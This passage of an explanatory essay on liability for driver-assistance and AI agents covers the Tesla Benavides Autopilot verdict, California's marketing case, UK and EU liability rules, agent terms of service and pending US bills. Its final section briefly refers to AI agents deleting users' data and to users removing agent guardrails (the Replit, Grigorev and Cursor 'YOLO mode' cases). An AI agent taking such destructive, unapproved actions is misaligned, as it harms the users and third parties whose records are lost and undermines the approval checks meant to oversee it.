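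There was also a good deal of evidence against Tesla. The company wrote in its manual that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but the car let McGee use it on a two-lane country road. In the three months he had owned the car, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which the car turned off Autopilot because he was not paying attention. He often then pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and carried on with Autopilot. On his last trip he had already received one strikeout and was one chime away from another. The car detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but did not sound an alert or brake.

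The strikeouts make this case useful for thinking about foreseeability. A maker usually knows only that some drivers will lapse, but Tesla's cars had recorded this driver lapsing about once every four days, and he could clear the penalty in a few seconds.

It is less certain whether a better design would have saved Benavides. Missy Cummings, an expert witness for the plaintiffs, said that the week-long suspension Tesla introduced in its 2023 recall would "probably" have kept McGee from using Autopilot that day. But she accepted that he might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot, and the plaintiffs' other main expert agreed that he could still have crashed. Judge Beth Bloom ruled that the plaintiffs did not have to exclude that possibility, because an injury can have several legal causes. They needed evidence that Tesla's design was more likely than not a substantial cause.

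Tesla also argued that it had no duty to warn that driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the question was instead whether it was obvious that a driver should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision, and she left that to the jury. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" that would avoid crashes. In a survey Tesla had commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. At one driver per car, the same share across two million cars would be about 140,000 people.

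### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, as Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant. The jury put the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

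Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. She found that the evidence "more than supported" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in a federal appeals court in July.

The size of the punitive award may be the easiest part to attack. Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to triple. Bloom used the full $129 million, which gives a limit of $387 million. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in support of Tesla, uses only Tesla's share, for a limit of about $128 million. The Chamber points out that, on Bloom's reading, a company 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation but could face $3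 million in punitive damages. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least apply the lower limit, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

A state appeals court took a more favourable view of Tesla in 2025, when it refused to allow punitive damages in a suit over the 2019 Delray Beach crash. It reasoned that Autopilot was state of the art, met industry and regulatory standards, and came with repeated warnings. The ruling was about punitive damages, so it does not settle whether the design was defective.

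### What makers say about cost and innovation

The Chamber argues that the verdict will be an "innovation tax". The plaintiffs said the Model S needed geofencing, a driver-facing camera and braking for hazards outside its lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needs them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its risk of liability by leaving out driver assistance, and other companies may draw that lesson.

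Extra features carry their own risks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the car behind may hit it. Jurors may also judge a 2019 car by what has become normal since, although Florida law requires them to apply the standards of the time.

The objection about braking is a good one, and Ford limited its cruise control for much the same reason. The objection about geofencing is weaker, because the plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors' Super Cruise already worked only on suitable roads by 2019. A feature can be feasible and reasonable before it becomes customary, and a test based on custom would give no maker a reason to introduce one first.

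The Chamber also assumes that partial automation saves lives, so that discouraging it would cause more deaths. The crash-rate studies described earlier found a clear safety benefit for emergency braking but not for partial automation. Makers might sell less Level 2 automation if they had to pay for its predictable misuse, but it is not clear that road deaths would rise.

The Chamber is probably right about warnings. It argues that lawyers' warnings about commonsense risks teach people to ignore warnings in general, and the research on drivers gives little reason to expect that more warnings in the manual would help much. But if warnings do so little, that strengthens the case for the design changes the Chamber opposes.

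### Other Tesla cases

The outcome in Benavides is atypical of these suits. Tesla won the first jury trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot. It argued that the driver had been drinking and that nothing showed he had switched Autopilot on, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Wins First Jury Trial Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*. Benavides was the first trial in which the victim was a bystander, who had accepted no duty to supervise anything. Jurors may be more willing to blame a driver for his own death than to deny compensation to a bystander's family.

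Tesla has settled several cases since the verdict. Two settlements came soon after it, one of them over a December 2019 crash that killed two people, according to FreightWaves' *Tesla settles two California Autopilot suits after recent Florida loss*. Electrek's *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* reports that in 2026 Tesla settled a suit over a driver who died when his Model S hit a parked fire truck. The judge in that case had found the name Autopilot "plausibly misleading". Electrek reads the settlements as an admission, but companies also settle claims they might win, to avoid legal costs and the risk of a very large award.

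A Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems, including by restricting punitive damages, but it stalled in committee in March 2026, according to Ifeng's technology news (2026).

### California's case over Tesla's marketing

California's Department of Motor Vehicles instead challenged what Tesla told its customers. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a claim that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The agency did not have to prove that an advertisement had caused a crash.

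An administrative law judge sided with the California DMV in November 2025. The ruling said Tesla's naming followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (California DMV, 2025) explains that the agency adopted the findings in December but put the manufacturing suspension on permanent hold. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name Autopilot or lose its dealer licence for a month.

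Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). It had already added the word "Supervised" to Full Self-Driving. It has sued to overturn the ruling, as heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling* reports.

A case like this can be brought before anyone is hurt. It also affects blame, because a driver who believed a misleading name has a better excuse. But the remedy changed only the wording, and owners who formed their habits under the old name still have the same cars.

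### Rules that move responsibility to the maker

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 tries to avoid the problem of lapsing supervision by letting the government authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to step in immediately. While an authorised feature is driving, the person in the driver's seat, the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for how the car drives. A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers to the regulator instead.

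The user-in-charge must still take over when the car signals them to, and loses the immunity if they don't do so in the time allowed. An earlier British law, from 2018, requires the insurer to pay people injured by a self-driving car, without their having to prove a software defect first. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the maker.

These protections do not cover Level 2 cars, so their drivers keep the full duty to watch the road. But the 2024 act makes it an offence to market such a car in a way likely to make people think they do not need to watch. The government has aimed to bring the whole system into effect in the second half of 2027.

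Some carmakers have accepted responsibility voluntarily. Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz has made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system, if the technology fails while driving. These promises cover systems that monitor the road without the driver's help, within narrow limits on where and how fast they drive. Neither company has offered the same for Level 2, where its liability would depend on millions of drivers it does not control.

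The European Union's new Product Liability Directive has a much wider reach. It covers products that go on sale from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking account of reasonably foreseeable use. The preamble extends this to some misuse, including what a user of machinery may do through lack of concentration, which quite closely describes a supervisor whose attention lapses.

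The directive also protects bystanders better than Florida's rule. The maker of a defective product owes a victim the same amount even if someone else was also at fault. If this rule had applied to the $129 million in Benavides, Tesla would have owed all of it and then tried to recover part from McGee. But the directive doesn't provide for punitive damages, so Tesla's total would have been much lower.

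| | Systems covered | Who pays an injured bystander | Effect of the user's lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida product liability | Any defective product, including Level 2 cars | Each party pays its own share | Reduces what the maker pays |
| UK acts of 2018 and 2024 | Cars authorised as self-driving | The car's insurer, which can then claim from the maker | No duty to watch, but the user must take over when asked |
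| EU directive | Products, including software | The maker, in full, if the product was defective | Can reduce the user's own claim, but not a bystander's |

Evidence is often the hardest part of such a claim. In Benavides, some of the crash data emerged late, which Tesla attributed to a mistake, according to Fortune. Under the directive, a court can order a company to disclose the evidence it holds, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

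### What agent makers ask of their users

Agent makers use their terms of service to assign users the duty to supervise. In the consumer terms that took effect in December 2024, OpenAI told users to check the output before using it, with human review "as appropriate", and limited its own liability to the greater of $100 or the last 12 months' fees. Someone paying $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240.

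Such terms put the duty view into a contract. Users agree to them, but few people read them, and the experiments on approval prompts show how poorly most people carry out the duty. The terms also bind only the parties, so they cannot take away the rights of a stranger whose data an agent leaks. Under the EU directive, a company cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person.

The directive would still not have compensated the businesses whose losses appear in earlier sections, because only individuals can claim under it. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not data used for professional purposes or purely financial losses. Someone whose agent destroyed the family photographs might have a claim, but PocketOS would not, and neither would a firm whose bookkeeping agent paid a fraudster.

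### Courts and the actions of agents

Older rules cover part of what AI agents do. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a binding contract even if no person reviewed its actions. Someone whose agent buys the wrong flight must therefore usually rely on the airline's refund policy.

In early rulings about AI systems, courts and tribunals have also refused to let companies disclaim responsibility for them. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement travel. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The same year, a federal judge in California allowed a discrimination suit to proceed against Workday, which supplies software that screens job applicants. The judge accepted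 that a supplier might be liable when employers delegate part of the hiring decision to it.

Neither case involved a user who approved a harmful action without reading it, but both suggest that courts will look for a company or person to hold responsible, rather than the software. A California law in force since January 2026 applies a similar principle. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that somebody else was partly at fault, so the maker and the supervisor can still dispute who is responsible.

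### Bills before Congress

Two proposals in Congress would move more of the cost to developers. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products, let people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings, and restrict contracts that waive those rights. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from 2026, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

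If "third parties" excludes the user, the draft would protect a stranger whose records an agent deleted but not the person who was supposed to be supervising the agent. That distinction would be defensible, because the user, unlike the stranger, chose the agent and its settings. Neither proposal is law, and the AI LEAD Act will lapse if this Congress ends in January without passing it.

### Incentives for makers and users

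Makers of AI agents can object to liability on grounds that carmakers cannot. A carmaker knows roughly what a crash can cost, but an agent's maker doesn't know whether the folder the agent is about to delete holds test files or a company's only customer records. A $20 subscription doesn't bring in enough money to cover the loss of a $1 million database. If developers had to cover every such loss, they would charge more, block more harmless actions, or refuse to let their agents work on live systems.

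They can also argue that full compensation would make users careless, since someone who knows the developer will pay has less reason to keep a backup. This worry is stronger for agents than for cars, because a driver risks their own life regardless of who is liable. But it applies mainly to the user's own losses, and comparative fault partly addresses it, because a user who bears two-thirds of a loss still has good reason to avoid it. Making users bear the whole loss creates the opposite problem, because the developer then has little reason to make deletions reversible, though it could do so for all its users at once.

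The incidents described earlier suggest a way to divide responsibility that accounts for both objections. The developer should bear most of the loss in the Replit case, because developers can easily enforce an approval step, while most users can't enforce one at all. The duty view fits Alexey Grigorev better, since he overrode his agent's advice, though the developer could still have made the recovery snapshots harder to wipe. The case of the Cursor user in "YOLO mode" falls between these two, because the user and the vendor both helped remove the guardrails.
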